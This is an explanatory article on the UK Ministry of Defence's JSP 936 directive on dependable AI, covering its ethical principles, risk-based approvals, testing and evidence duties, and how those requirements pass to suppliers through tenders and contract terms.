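# JSP 936: how the UK Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI reach its suppliers and contracts

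## What is JSP 936, and whom does it bind?

JSP 936 is the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) directive on artificial intelligence (AI). It sets out what MOD staff must do when they plan, buy, build, use or retire a system that contains AI. JSP stands for Joint Service Publication, a policy document that applies across the armed forces and the civilian department. Other JSPs cover health and safety, statistics and risk management, and according to the MOD's *Joint Service Publication (JSP)* page, some are unpublished. A JSP is an internal instruction, not a law, so JSP 936 binds a company that sells to the MOD only to the extent that the company's contract requires it to comply.

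Many of those contracts come from Defence Equipment and Support, the MOD organisation that buys and supports most equipment for the armed forces. In the year to March 2026 it managed 2,555 contracts and spent £13.257 billion on equipment and support, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). On 1 April 2025 it joined the National Armaments Director Group, which puts the MOD's science, buying, digital and support organisations under one official, and the merger was complete a year later. Defence Equipment and Support remains an executive agency, with delegated powers over its staff and budget, for one more year. Its work now falls under the Group's new business areas. One of them, National Armaments Materiel, was formerly part of Defence Equipment and Support, according to the Ministry of Defence's *National Armaments Director Group* page.

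### From two papers in 2022 to a directive in 2024

The MOD published two documents on 15 June 2022. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) set out how the UK would prioritise research, development and experiment in military AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) added five ethical principles, which the MOD had developed with the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a government unit for trustworthy technology, as the unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) explains. In the same policy paper, the MOD would not rule out putting AI in weapons, but it wanted "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It added that real-time human supervision might sometimes limit performance unnecessarily. The Bishop of Oxford challenged that passage in the House of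 Lords, in a question reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022).

A House of Lords committee then examined AI in weapon systems during the 2023–24 session and titled its report "Proceed with Caution". The Ministry of Defence published the government's reply, *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, in February 2024.

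Principles that general don't give a project team a procedure, and JSP 936 was the MOD's attempt to supply one. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the MOD had recently issued it internally. The panel, a group of inside and outside experts, has advised the MOD on AI ethics since 2021. The public text followed as version 1.1 of Part 1, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), dated November 2024. Its 209 numbered paragraphs turn the principles into duties that run from the first idea for a system to its disposal. "Dependable" refers to how far a user can rely on the system to work safely, securely and correctly in a given setting. The MOD requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it, but offers no scale for measuring dependability.

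The directive also sets out who is responsible for what, with the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the MOD's most senior civil servants, at the top. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Paul Lincoln, who then held the post, told the Lords inquiry that he had overall responsibility to ministers for implementing the AI strategy. Each of the MOD's component organisations, such as the Army or Defence Equipment and Support, must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance every year, backed by auditable evidence. Each must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to oversee responsible AI in that organisation.

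These officers make sure that processes, training and escalation routes exist. They do not test or certify anything, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first public report on them. Project teams and their senior owners manage most of the risk. Two central bodies support the officers. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy on AI ethics, and the Defence AI Centre (DAIC) gives technical guidance and helps to manage the JSP. The MOD's digital chief, whose post is in the National Armaments Director Group, is now responsible for developing the DAIC, according to the Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*.

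Since the reorganisation, the directive no longer quite matches the MOD's structure. The 2025 report names separate RAISOs for Defence Equipment and Support, the defence science laboratory, the infrastructure organisation and the business services arm. All four now belong wholly or partly to the Group, which did not exist when the MOD wrote the text.

### The five principles as duties

Under human-centricity, teams must assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life. They begin by identifying everyone who interacts with the system or whom it affects, and the Ministry of Defence directive lists MOD personnel, civilians and "targets of military action" as examples. They must then assess the impact on each group and justify any harm against the benefits. It may seem odd to count the targets, since a weapon exists to harm them. The MOD deals with this by separating harmful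 effects from intended military effects, and asks teams to show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider damage. To help, it borrows a checklist from its JSP on human security. (The directive announces seven factors and then lists eight, from physical harm to access to food.)

Responsibility means that every agreed use of a system must have a statement of where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable. If the use changes, for example when a system bought to watch the open sea moves to a crowded port, the team must review both points.

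The third principle, understanding, requires teams to identify the groups that deal with the system, such as designers, operators, regulators and allied forces, and work out how much each group needs to understand to act responsibly. Teams do not have to explain every output, because the MOD concedes that it can be difficult or impossible to explain a single decision by a machine-learning system in human terms. Where nobody can explain an individual decision, the MOD relies on testing to show how the system performs overall.

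For bias and harm mitigation, teams must analyse the data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias that could cause unintended harm. Where harm may arise, they must plan how to monitor and reduce it. They must also consider what harm could follow from deliberate bias, such as over-representing a rare type of vehicle in the training data so that the model learns to recognise it.

Reliability covers correct operation, robustness to unexpected inputs and security. Teams must set performance targets for where and how the AI will work, and show that the AI meets them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. An AI system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which its makers designed it and in which they have shown that it works. The MOD does not expect error-free behaviour even inside that domain, so teams must also limit what the system can do by area, time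 or function.

These duties set no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum error rate or a fixed level of acceptable bias, and the MOD says a good result will look different for each use. The directive mostly requires people to investigate, record their findings and make decisions, so the quality of the evidence and of the people who judge it matters more than it would under a rule with a pass mark.

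### "Must", "should" and the edges of the scope

In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice, which staff ought to consider and apply as far as they can. Staff must label every in-scope digital system as AI-based, and they must state on a document or image that AI helped to produce it. But when an AI system advises an operator, identifying other sources of the same information is only a "should" for the team, even though it could show how heavily the operator relies on the machine.

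The MOD defines AI broadly, as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and its chart of typical techniques runs from linear regression to large language models. Taken alone, that would sweep in a great deal of ordinary software. Scope therefore depends on existing risk management and, in particular, on whether the MOD developed or bought the item for a specific defence need. The in-scope examples include:

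- software that detects and identifies objects in surveillance and reconnaissance
- reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in command systems and autonomous vehicles
- large language models in human resources applications
- tools that help staff to plan operations, allocate tasks or organise logistics

JSP 936 does not cover public search engines or predictive text on commercial messaging services. It also excludes common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, when the material they produce carries little risk. Because this exclusion depends on how the tool is used, an assistant that is out of scope for routine notes could come into scope when someone gives it riskier work. Staff remain responsible for checking the output in either case.

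New projects must apply the directive as soon as someone sees that AI might be used, while older AI still in service "should" be aligned with it. If a team cannot meet a requirement at all, the MOD allows "tailoring", which means the team may depart from the requirement but must assess and manage the resulting risk. The two paragraphs on tailoring don't limit how far a team may depart from a requirement or specify a special approver. The added risk goes into the general ethical risk process, which determines how senior a project's approver must be.

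The rule in paragraph 15 of JSP 936 binds all MOD staff in every phase of a system's life, especially researchers, those who set requirements, delivery teams, trials units, policy makers and the people who use the system. In paragraph 14, the MOD writes that meeting the requirements "should be a shared endeavour" with suppliers. The directive defines "should" as a recommendation, and this one is addressed to the MOD's side. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, also classes the document as applying mainly to government.

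Later statements fit this reading. The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in April 2026 that the MOD engages with industry "solely within agreed contractual arrangements" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2026). The lawyer Tom Whittaker notes that the MOD does not expect companies to appoint a RAISO (Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*). The instructions in the directive's chapter on suppliers are for the MOD teams that write the contracts.

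### Judging how a system works, not what it does

According to the cover note before JSP 936's numbered paragraphs, compliance depends on how an AI system does something, not on what it does. For that reason, the Ministry of Defence declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems.

There is a decent case for this approach. The surveillance software from the list above might satisfy all five principles if it is trained on representative data, used only on terrain where the MOD has tested it, and checked by an analyst. The same software, performing the same function in another climate without the analyst, might fail several. A list of banned products would not capture that difference, and it would go out of date quickly because the field changes so fast. According to the Ministry of Defence report of 2025, MOD teams and industry have both welcomed the flexibility, though they are the people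 a stricter rule would have constrained.

JSP 936 names no forbidden system, which is the obvious objection to it. In September 2022 a peer had already asked, in a written question, whether officers would get guidance on the acceptability of particular weapons, practices and uses (Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022)). JSP 936 gave them a process, so an officer with a doubtful proposal, or a company wondering whether to invest in one, cannot simply look up whether it is acceptable.

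The MOD does not fully follow its own rule either. The cover note says that some concept might be "fundamentally and intrinsically incapable" of safe and ethical delivery, though it calls this unlikely. The MOD would then be ruling out a system because of what it does. The directive also singles out AI in kinetic effects, which in practice means weapons, for special attention. So the MOD already considers a system's function when deciding how closely to examine it, but does not prohibit systems on that basis.

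JSP 936 does set limits. Teams must halt development or use when the ethical risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, and they must not adopt AI that they cannot assure well enough. The law of armed conflict applies whatever a JSP contains. James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, went further than the directive when he told MPs that the UK has no fully autonomous weapon systems and no intention of developing them, in remarks carried by AJ Bell's *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems*. But a later government could drop that intention without amending JSP 936, and the directive's limits take effect only if someone inside the MOD judges that a case has crossed them.

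Outsiders will rarely see that judgement. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, lists secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors among the reasons to worry about human control. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, called for firmer protection in the same month. The lack of a list would matter less if the MOD published how it had decided the hard cases.

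The cover note also describes the JSP as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. An organisation that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply, but the note sets no deadline. This was probably realistic in 2024, when many AI projects were already under way, but it is in tension with the word "must". In October 2025, Pollard told Parliament more firmly that the JSP "mandates" attention to safety, ethics and law in all AI use cases (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025)). Both descriptions are accurate, because the duties are compulsory on paper but a given project may not have met them.

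### Part 2 and the two-year review

Part 1 of JSP 936 is the directive, and Part 2 is the guidance. Part 2 contains much of the practical detail, including the framework for assessing ethical risk and a fuller account of the RAISO's job. In the November 2024 cover note, the MOD still promised to develop Part 2 "over the course of 2024". In the meantime, staff had early versions of several tools, including a template for model cards (short records of a model's purpose, performance and limits), sets of assurance questions and a collection of case studies.

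Some version of Part 2 exists. A website on military AI ethics, built with the MOD's science laboratory, lists it as the "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit". The undated page says the toolkit is not available to the general public, though this may change (*Supporting Resources*). Another page on the site, *The UK's AI Principles*, refers project teams to a five-question primer in the toolkit's first appendix. A supplier has to ask a contact in the MOD to see the questions. The DAIC has published an AI Practitioner's Handbook, which broadly follows the life of an AI system and gives industry a step-by-step guide to assurance, but its section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker described it.

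The MOD also promised to review the JSP at least every two years, so version 1.1 was due for review by November 2026. No revised Part 1 appears to have been published by early December. In October 2025 the MOD wrote that it would "iterate" the policy, but gave no date. In June 2026, *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) still relied on Part 1 in examining the practical difficulties of applying it. A review need not lead to a new edition, and the MOD may have finished one internally, since it circulated the original to staff months before the public saw it. Until a newer text appears, version 1.1 is the one suppliers can read, and it still describes the MOD as it was before the National Armaments Director Group existed.

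## What evidence does the directive demand over a system's life?

Under version 1.1, a team must produce its first piece of evidence, an AI ethical risk assessment, before the system exists. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires every project that develops or uses AI to begin with this assessment and to repeat it whenever a change in the project's scope or output alters the overall risk. AI Knowledge Tree's *How often are ethical risk assessments required?* gives examples of such changes, including a move from non-operational to operational use and an update that adds new learning capabilities. The page belongs to a set of public AI ethics cards that Dstl, the MOD's science laboratory, commissioned from a team led by King's College London.

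### Who approves a project

The team rates each use of AI by how likely its ethical risks are and how much harm they would do. The rating determines who must approve that use.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical | Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Severe | Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example the MOD's central committees for requirements and investment |
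| Moderate | The component organisation, which may delegate to its business-level processes |
| Minor | The component organisation, which may delegate to its business-level processes |

A cheap project can therefore end up in front of ministers, even if its budget would never have taken it there.

The risk labels are inconsistent. AI Knowledge Tree's *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?* lists only four ratings and leaves out "severe". JSP 936 requires the senior owner of a "medium or high risk" project to inform the RAISO, but neither "medium" nor "high" is one of its five ratings. A cautious owner would treat "moderate" as "medium".

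The level of approval should follow the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the planned controls working. This makes sense because the approver then judges the system as the MOD intends to use it. But at the start of a project the residual risk is a forecast. Suppose a team proposes software that picks out possible targets, and the risk would be severe if nobody checked its output. The team plans for an analyst to confirm every detection, which lowers the rating to moderate, so the component organisation can approve the project itself. If the analyst later confirms detections without properly checking them because of time pressure, the rating was wrong and the wrong people made the decision. Part 1 sets no standard of proof for the controls that justify a lower rating.

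### Weapons, contentious uses and the duty to halt

JSP 936 gives special attention to weapons and to AI in "novel and contentious applications". Teams must refer both kinds of project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, and notify the DAIC, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether that condition applies to weapons or only to other projects. If it applies to weapons, a weapons project with a moderate residual rating could stay within its component organisation. The Ministry of Defence report of 2025 does not settle this, stating only that novel, higher-risk or contentious uses "may" need consideration or sign-off at very senior levels, including by ministers.

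Software can also shape an attack without controlling a weapon. At a December 2025 meeting recorded in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), participants warned that tools used before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" but significant influence on it. A program that chooses which footage an analyst watches first might be one of these tools, and a team could easily rate it as an office aid. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the meeting that a false output causes harm only if a person accepts and acts on it. Controls should therefore focus on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the output. By that test, a human check should lower the residual rating only if the person has the time and information to disagree.

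Teams must halt development or use when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or there is a catastrophic risk. They must do so "in a safe manner", presumably because switching off a system during an operation can endanger the people who depend on it. If a system in service behaves outside its acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Part 1 doesn't name who must give the order. It also states that ethical risks may require trade-offs with military effectiveness, and makes the RAISO responsible for ensuring that someone identifies and manages the risks of those trade-offs.

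### What the public cards reveal about the toolkit

Although Part 2 is unpublished, the card on ethical risk prints the toolkit's five opening questions in full, so a supplier can read them without asking a contact in the MOD:

- What are you trying to achieve?
- Why are you using AI?
- Who might be affected, and how?
- Where will people use the system?
- How might it fail, and what would follow?

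The last question also covers misuse and the downsides of not using the system at all. Teams don't have to answer everything at once, so they record what they know in an evidence log and add to it as the project goes on. The toolkit also contains a tool for identifying the people affected, a one-page question sheet for each principle and a library of earlier cases.

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (September 2024) describe how Dstl arranged these parts. In stage one, the team uses the questions and the library to sort its risks. A project that scores medium or higher goes on to stage two, where the team should consult relevant experts. High and very high scores require more senior approval, with support from ethics specialists. Panel members asked who would keep the risk log up to date and where the MOD would find the expertise. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel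 minutes* (2024) record a warning at the previous meeting that the assessment must not become a "tick-box exercise".

For urgent military needs, the MOD may change how it handles a risk and who owns it, but the card offers no exemption from ethics. AI Knowledge Tree remarks that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage" and suggests that teams in a hurry start with the case library, since someone may already have done much of the work. That is sensible advice if they check that the old case matches the new one.

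### Who answers for the evidence

Project teams gather most of the evidence. The senior leaders who oversee a system must take advice from qualified people, review the system's ethical risks and keep a record that supports their decisions. The RAISO must make sure that every AI project in the organisation has appropriate assurance, and must set up roles with clear responsibilities and competencies.

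For projects that are large or carry significant ethical risk, the Ministry of Defence recommends an ethics manager and an independent ethics assurance mechanism. An existing safety or quality manager can serve as the ethics manager if they are competent and independent enough. Neither measure is mandatory, which seems weak for the projects where outside review of the evidence would help most.

The executive board's annual Statement of AI Ethical Assurance covers the organisation's AI as a whole, so it is not a certificate for any particular system. Before the MOD uses AI or data from outside the UK, the RAISO must be satisfied that they meet the 2022 policy, and this check includes a statement of ethical assurance. When British AI goes to a partner country, the RAISO "should", as far as possible, be satisfied that its use there would be in line with the policy.

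Responsibility can also become unclear when a system moves within the MOD, for example from Defence Equipment and Support to the Royal Air Force. The outgoing RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper accountability arrangements, and the new RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using the product. In October 2025, the Ministry of Defence expected more such transfers from research and buying organisations to operational ones. Ministry of Defence minutes record that two months later, the head of the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit told the ethics panel that the MOD was still clarifying working relationships after its reorganisation. Until those relationships are clear, an outgoing RAISO may struggle to establish who is accountable in the receiving organisation.

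### From hazard analysis to monitoring

The MOD does not prescribe a development method. According to Whittaker, the DAIC's handbook for practitioners treats assurance as a cycle of reviews. The duties in JSP 936 fit that description, starting with plans that must include steps for meeting the ethical principles throughout the system's life.

The team must then carry out a hazard analysis to identify any new hazards the AI introduces. For machine learning, this should include failures in the data. If an aircraft will fly in winter and the AI's training images contain no snow, that gap is a hazard. The team must pass any new hazard to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, who turn it into further requirements.

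Requirements are harder to handle in AI than in ordinary software. Engineers normally break down a broad requirement, such as "detect vehicles from this height", into detailed ones, and link each of these to a piece of code and a test. With a learned model, they often can't link the detailed requirements this way, because the model learned to recognise vehicles from examples and no line of code contains the rule. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires the team to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the broad requirement. The requirements must also describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed. For systems with major risk or above, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get the appropriate level of management to agree.

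Data must then serve much of the purpose that detailed requirements serve elsewhere, so the MOD requires three separate sets. The developers fit the model to training data and use test data to decide when it has learned enough. A separate team uses verification data to check the result. (Machine-learning engineers usually call the second set "validation data" and the third "test data", which could easily confuse a supplier.) The sets need to be separate because developers who keep adjusting a model against the same images will eventually fit it to those images. Where possible, the verifiers should collect their own data. Teams must also record where all data came from, and should take care with synthetic images, since a model may rely on features that a person wouldn't notice.

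Testing must cover the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. The team must also show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside that domain. For the aircraft, that could mean flying it into smoke to check that the model flags its uncertainty or hands over to an operator. AI Knowledge Tree adds that developers need evidence from degraded conditions as well as normal ones. If the MOD buys a robotic or autonomous system from the civilian market, the team must identify how military use differs and test for any drop in performance. If the team tests on one computer and deploys on another, it must also analyse the difference between them.

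Retraining can damage abilities that a model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model that has learned to recognise a new type of lorry may have become worse at recognising tanks. After an update, the team must therefore retest the old behaviour (regression testing) as well as test the new.

Once the system is in use, its operators must monitor its surroundings, to make sure it stays inside the domain, and must also monitor its performance. They must do both at an "appropriate rate", which Part 1 does not define. Performance is much harder to monitor, because a false alarm comes to light when someone looks at the image, but nobody may ever find out that the model missed a vehicle. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper that argues for repeated review, warns that many problems with military AI will appear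 only after failures have caused harm. To find missed vehicles, a team could send human analysts a random sample of footage, including footage in which the model found nothing. The MOD recommends additional expert checks for important or risky decisions.

### Assurance risk and the comparison with what came before

Even a careful team may be unable to establish how far it can rely on a system. The MOD calls this "assurance risk", meaning the risk that comes from the assurance process itself. It may arise from vague requirements, broken traceability, excessive complexity, or behaviour that is unpredictable or changes over time. In some applications this risk will be too great, and the MOD must not adopt AI for them. Where the MOD can tolerate the risk, the amount of assurance must match the harm that wrong outputs could cause.

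Some wrong outputs may be acceptable if the wider system still produces an acceptable result. Wood similarly argues that critics who look only at an autonomous weapon's own reliability leave out the institutions and operational procedures around it. That is fair, although a procedure that can catch a model's errors when done well can let them through when rushed.

The MOD also allows a team to argue that AI is no riskier than the technology or human judgement it replaces. In its example, AI route planning should carry no greater risk of failure than planning by a person. AI Knowledge Tree's *Measuring Reliability* requires an AI system to perform at least as reliably as its predecessor. This test is reasonable because rejecting an imperfect machine may mean keeping a worse human process.

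The argument that the model is "no worse than an analyst" is weak if the MOD never recorded how many vehicles its analysts missed. The team could test analysts and the model on the same verification images, but analysts in a trial know that someone is watching them and may be less tired than at the end of a night shift.

Analysts and a model with the same error rate can also carry different risks. Fifty analysts make different mistakes, but fifty aircraft with the same model may all miss the same camouflaged vehicle, and an enemy who discovers the weakness can exploit it everywhere. If use grows and the model examines ten times as many images at the same error rate, it also makes ten times as many errors. A team that relies on the comparison should therefore consider the kinds of error and the expected volume of use, as well as the average error rate.

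### A worked example: finding vehicles from the air

Suppose a team testing an object-recognition model for an uncrewed aircraft wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the model misses fewer than 1% of the vehicles it should find. Both figures are illustrative, since JSP 936 sets neither.

If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 299 trials, so the team needs 299 trials without a miss. If it allows one miss, it must also count the chance of exactly one, which raises the number of trials needed to 473.

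Even a model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would pass the test that allows no misses only about 22% of the time. A perfect score also warrants scrutiny. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* advises testers to try to make a system fail, and warns that those who find no negative evidence probably haven't looked hard enough.

The trials must also be independent and represent real use. Three hundred frames from one video of one lorry are closer to a single trial than to 300. For a rare type of vehicle, the team may struggle to find 299 separate examples and be tempted to use synthetic images. None of these trials measures false alarms, so the team also needs scenes with no vehicle.

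If the aircraft must work in daylight, at dusk and over snow, the team needs 299 trials with no miss in each condition, 897 in total, to make the same claim about each. Dividing the original 299 trials among the three conditions would give about 100 for each, and a result with no misses would show only that the miss rate in each condition was below about 3%.

After retraining, a team can't assume the 897 results still hold, because they came from the old model. If it retrained every month and wanted new evidence for the same claim each time, it would need 10,764 trials a year. It could reuse old images, but each reuse gives the developers another chance to fit the model to them. It could also argue that a small update needs less testing. The MOD requires regression tests but sets no minimum number, so the risk owner has to decide whether the evidence is adequate.

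## How do the requirements pass to a supplier through a contract?

When a company has built the model, the risk owner can judge only the evidence the company hands over, and the company only has to hand over what its contract requires. The MOD's duties reach the company in several steps. A project team turns the directive into a requirement for one system, and commercial staff turn that requirement into tender questions and contract terms. The company then delivers the system and its evidence. The MOD accepts or rejects them, and monitors the system in use.

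Suppose a British company makes a small self-driving vehicle that carries parts around factories, and the Army wants to use the vehicle to carry supplies around a depot. The company built the vision software on a free model from an American developer. That is an ordinary way to make such a product, and most of the MOD's rules on suppliers would apply.

### What teams must ask for, and what they only should

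Most of these rules are in paragraphs 198 to 204 of JSP 936. The general rule is that the MOD must have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it makes itself or has made for it. The table lists the more specific duties, including two from earlier chapters of JSP 936.

| What the MOD has to arrange | Paragraph | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of how a civilian robotic or autonomous system copes with military use | 36 | Must |
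| A check that AI or data from abroad meets the 2022 ethics policy | 113 | Must |
| Proof that the supplier is competent | 200 | Must |
| An argument that third-party software has not undermined confidence in the AI | 201 | Must |
| A record of where all training and test data came from | 202 | Must |
| Support through the system's life, with access to data, algorithms and models | 203 | Should |
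| Clear ownership of intellectual property in data, algorithms, models and tests | 203 | Should |
| Assessment of foreign export controls on data, algorithms and models | 204 | Should |

The compulsory duties mostly concern evidence at the time of purchase, while the recommended ones concern what the MOD will need years later. This division is awkward because a team must retest a model's old behaviour after an update, yet it only "should" secure the access to data and models that it may need to do so.

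The weaker word makes sense when a company sells the same model to a hundred customers, because the company may refuse to hand the model over or charge a great deal for it, and the MOD doesn't need the inner workings of every subscription tool. But "must" would have been better for a system that the MOD expects to retrain.

A supplier's proof of competence has to match the AI's intended use. If the AI affects safety, the supplier must show that it has suitable people, processes and experience, and supply evidence for the safety argument. The depot vehicle could injure someone, so a good record in factories would help but wouldn't be enough. The MOD also calls it "essential" that suppliers understand its policies and security rules, but this applies only to those "delivering directly into Defence organisations", so the American developer might never hear of JSP 936.

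Because the vehicle is a civilian product, the team must work out how a depot differs from a factory. The team can't do that unless the company discloses the conditions it designed the vehicle for. The MOD wants particular attention to deliberate interference, which factory robots rarely face. For example, an intruder might move a sign to send the vehicle the wrong way.

The rule on foreign AI applies even if someone in the UK trains the AI further, so it would seem to cover the American model inside the British product. The RAISO, or a delegate, can check that model only after learning it is there.

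The record of origins must cover the data's legal and ethical compliance and include data that the MOD supplied, but paragraph 202 does not assign this work to anyone. The company could document its factory footage and the Army its depot footage, but perhaps neither could document the data the American developer used. The contract therefore has to divide up the work and specify what happens when a record is missing.

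### One standard, with weaker evidence

In October 2025 an MP asked the government about the merits of requiring transparency, testing and accountability in private contracts for defence AI. According to Parallel Parliament, the defence minister Luke Pollard replied on 17 October that JSP 936 requires systems the MOD buys to "meet the same standards and give the same level of assurance" as its own. He did not say that the MOD would write any of these requirements into contracts.

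In paragraph 201, the MOD accepts that it is a challenge to assure third-party software "to the same degree as bespoke software". Most AI developers use third-party software, so the difficulty affects most purchases.

Both statements can be true if the standard stays the same and the evidence changes. The vehicle company can't inspect how the American developer trained the model, but it could test the finished vehicle more heavily, limit its speed and fit a separate sensor that stops it before a collision. Teams must require "compelling arguments" of this kind. If the arguments fall short, the MOD may have to produce the missing evidence itself, and if too much uncertainty remains, it must not adopt the AI. Pollard's answer fairly describes what the MOD has to achieve but leaves out how hard that can be.

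Pollard also said the MOD would look to use Britain's market of independent assurance companies. Two months later, the MOD appointed Deloitte to provide AI assurance support to the DAIC under one of five lots worth £17.5 million in total, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025). This gives the MOD more expertise but does not oblige suppliers to submit their systems to an outside check.

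### From requirement to tender

The project team writes the requirement, and it is hard to hold the supplier to anything the team leaves out. Under the draft terms in Dstl's *Contract Purchase Agreement PA0000004114* (2026), goods need only be fit for a purpose that someone has stated or "made known expressly" to the contractor. If the Army asks for a vehicle that avoids people and doesn't mention snow or darkness, the company could deliver one that works only in dry weather and daylight and argue that it has kept to the contract.

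Commercial staff then question the bidders. If staff don't ask about training data or third-party software, the MOD may choose a company that can't produce the evidence, and find out after the other bidders have left the competition.

Good answers in a bid can also stop being binding once the contract is signed. The Dstl draft includes an "entire agreement" clause, under which the signed contract replaces earlier negotiations and undertakings. If the vehicle company promises in its bid to share all its test results, the MOD may be unable to enforce that promise unless the contract repeats it.

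One recent notice gives an idea of what the MOD asks. The Ministry of Defence's *Programme Frontier*, published in July 2026, announced a programme worth about £100 million to apply the most advanced AI to military problems, starting with cyber defence. Its six illustrative criteria are:

- a measurable reduction in cyber risk
- readiness for use
- understanding of defence
- security and hosting
- whole-life cost
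- UK control

The last of these overlaps with the directive's concern about foreign restrictions. None of them covers where the training data came from, and the notice does not refer to JSP 936. But the MOD was still open to testing the criteria with suppliers, and the full tender documents could add more. It would be sensible to include the directive's compulsory questions in those documents, since the MOD wants these tools on its live networks within months.

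### The AI Model Arena

The MOD can also test bidders' models before it chooses between them. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (November 2025) introduced a secure platform that can assess up to 100 models at once. The Centre developed it with the British company Advai and a government fund for national security technology. The platform went live in March 2026, according to *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

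The Arena measures performance, reliability, robustness and security, using defence requirements "such as JSP 936". These categories closely match the directive's reliability principle but provide much less evidence on the other four principles. A model could therefore score well even if nobody has established who is accountable for its use or whether its developer obtained the training data lawfully. The DAIC presents the Arena as an early filter, with more comprehensive testing to follow before deployment.

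In September 2026 the MOD opened an Arena competition for software that detects military objects from a swarm of autonomous drones. The Ministry of Defence's notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, states that it would judge suppliers on how their models performed, "rather than on written proposals alone". The first stage was due to run from 16 September to 11 October, and the second, with increasingly representative data, until 30 October. A third stage was planned for early 2027. The notice does not refer to JSP 936 either.

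Choosing suppliers this way means a company can't make up for a poor detection rate with a persuasive bid, and a small firm without professional bid writers has a better chance. The feedback that helps suppliers improve could also lead them to fit their models to the Arena's images, so the MOD would need new images for the final check.

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, criticises the Arena for lacking a permanent footing, a published forward plan and a defined route into later monitoring. The missing route into monitoring matters most for assurance. If a drone model found 95% of vehicles in the Arena but 85% in service, the people monitoring the drones would need the Arena figure to see that performance had fallen.

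### What can bind the supplier

The simplest way for the MOD to pass the requirements to a supplier is to write them into the contract's specification, which describes what the supplier must provide. The MOD can also include DEFCONs, its standard contract conditions, or require the supplier to meet Defence Standards (Def Stans), its technical standards.

Where AI affects safety, two Def Stans may apply. Def Stan 00-056 covers safety management for a whole system, such as the depot vehicle, and Def Stan 00-055 covers the safety of its software and other programmable parts. When the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, machine learning was the only kind of AI Def Stan 00-055 addressed. A team that buys another kind, such as a system of hand-written expert rules, may therefore have to add its own requirements. Both Def Stans are safety standards, so they would probably do little to stop a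 human resources tool from ranking candidates unfairly.

Quality conditions in the contract could cover that tool. MOD teams must apply JSP 940, the quality policy, to all AI products, and their quality checks must include compliance with ethical requirements. Like JSP 936, JSP 940 applies to the supplier only if the team puts matching conditions in the contract.

DEFCON 658, the standard condition on cyber security, is a good model for a condition on AI. The MOD gives each contract one of the cyber risk profiles defined in Def Stan 05-138. An AI condition could use the directive's five ethical risk ratings in the same way.

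A limited search of published MOD tenders and contracts found none that refers to JSP 936 or sets AI-specific terms, and no AI contract from Defence Equipment and Support. Such terms may still exist. For example, the MOD issued the bid pack for its own AI support contracts through its Defence Sourcing Portal, and the contracts it does publish can be heavily redacted.

One of those redacted contracts, the Ministry of Defence's *RCO AIX Project Red Kite*, shows what the MOD did before the directive. It is an RAF agreement with the company Applied AGI to develop AI systems. The contract does not mention JSP 936, but this is not a failing, because its security letter dates from December 2023. The project-specific DEFCONs cover matters such as intellectual property, cyber security and personal data, and none deals specifically with AI. The contract sets no specific quality management requirements,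 though the company must still deliver products that conform.

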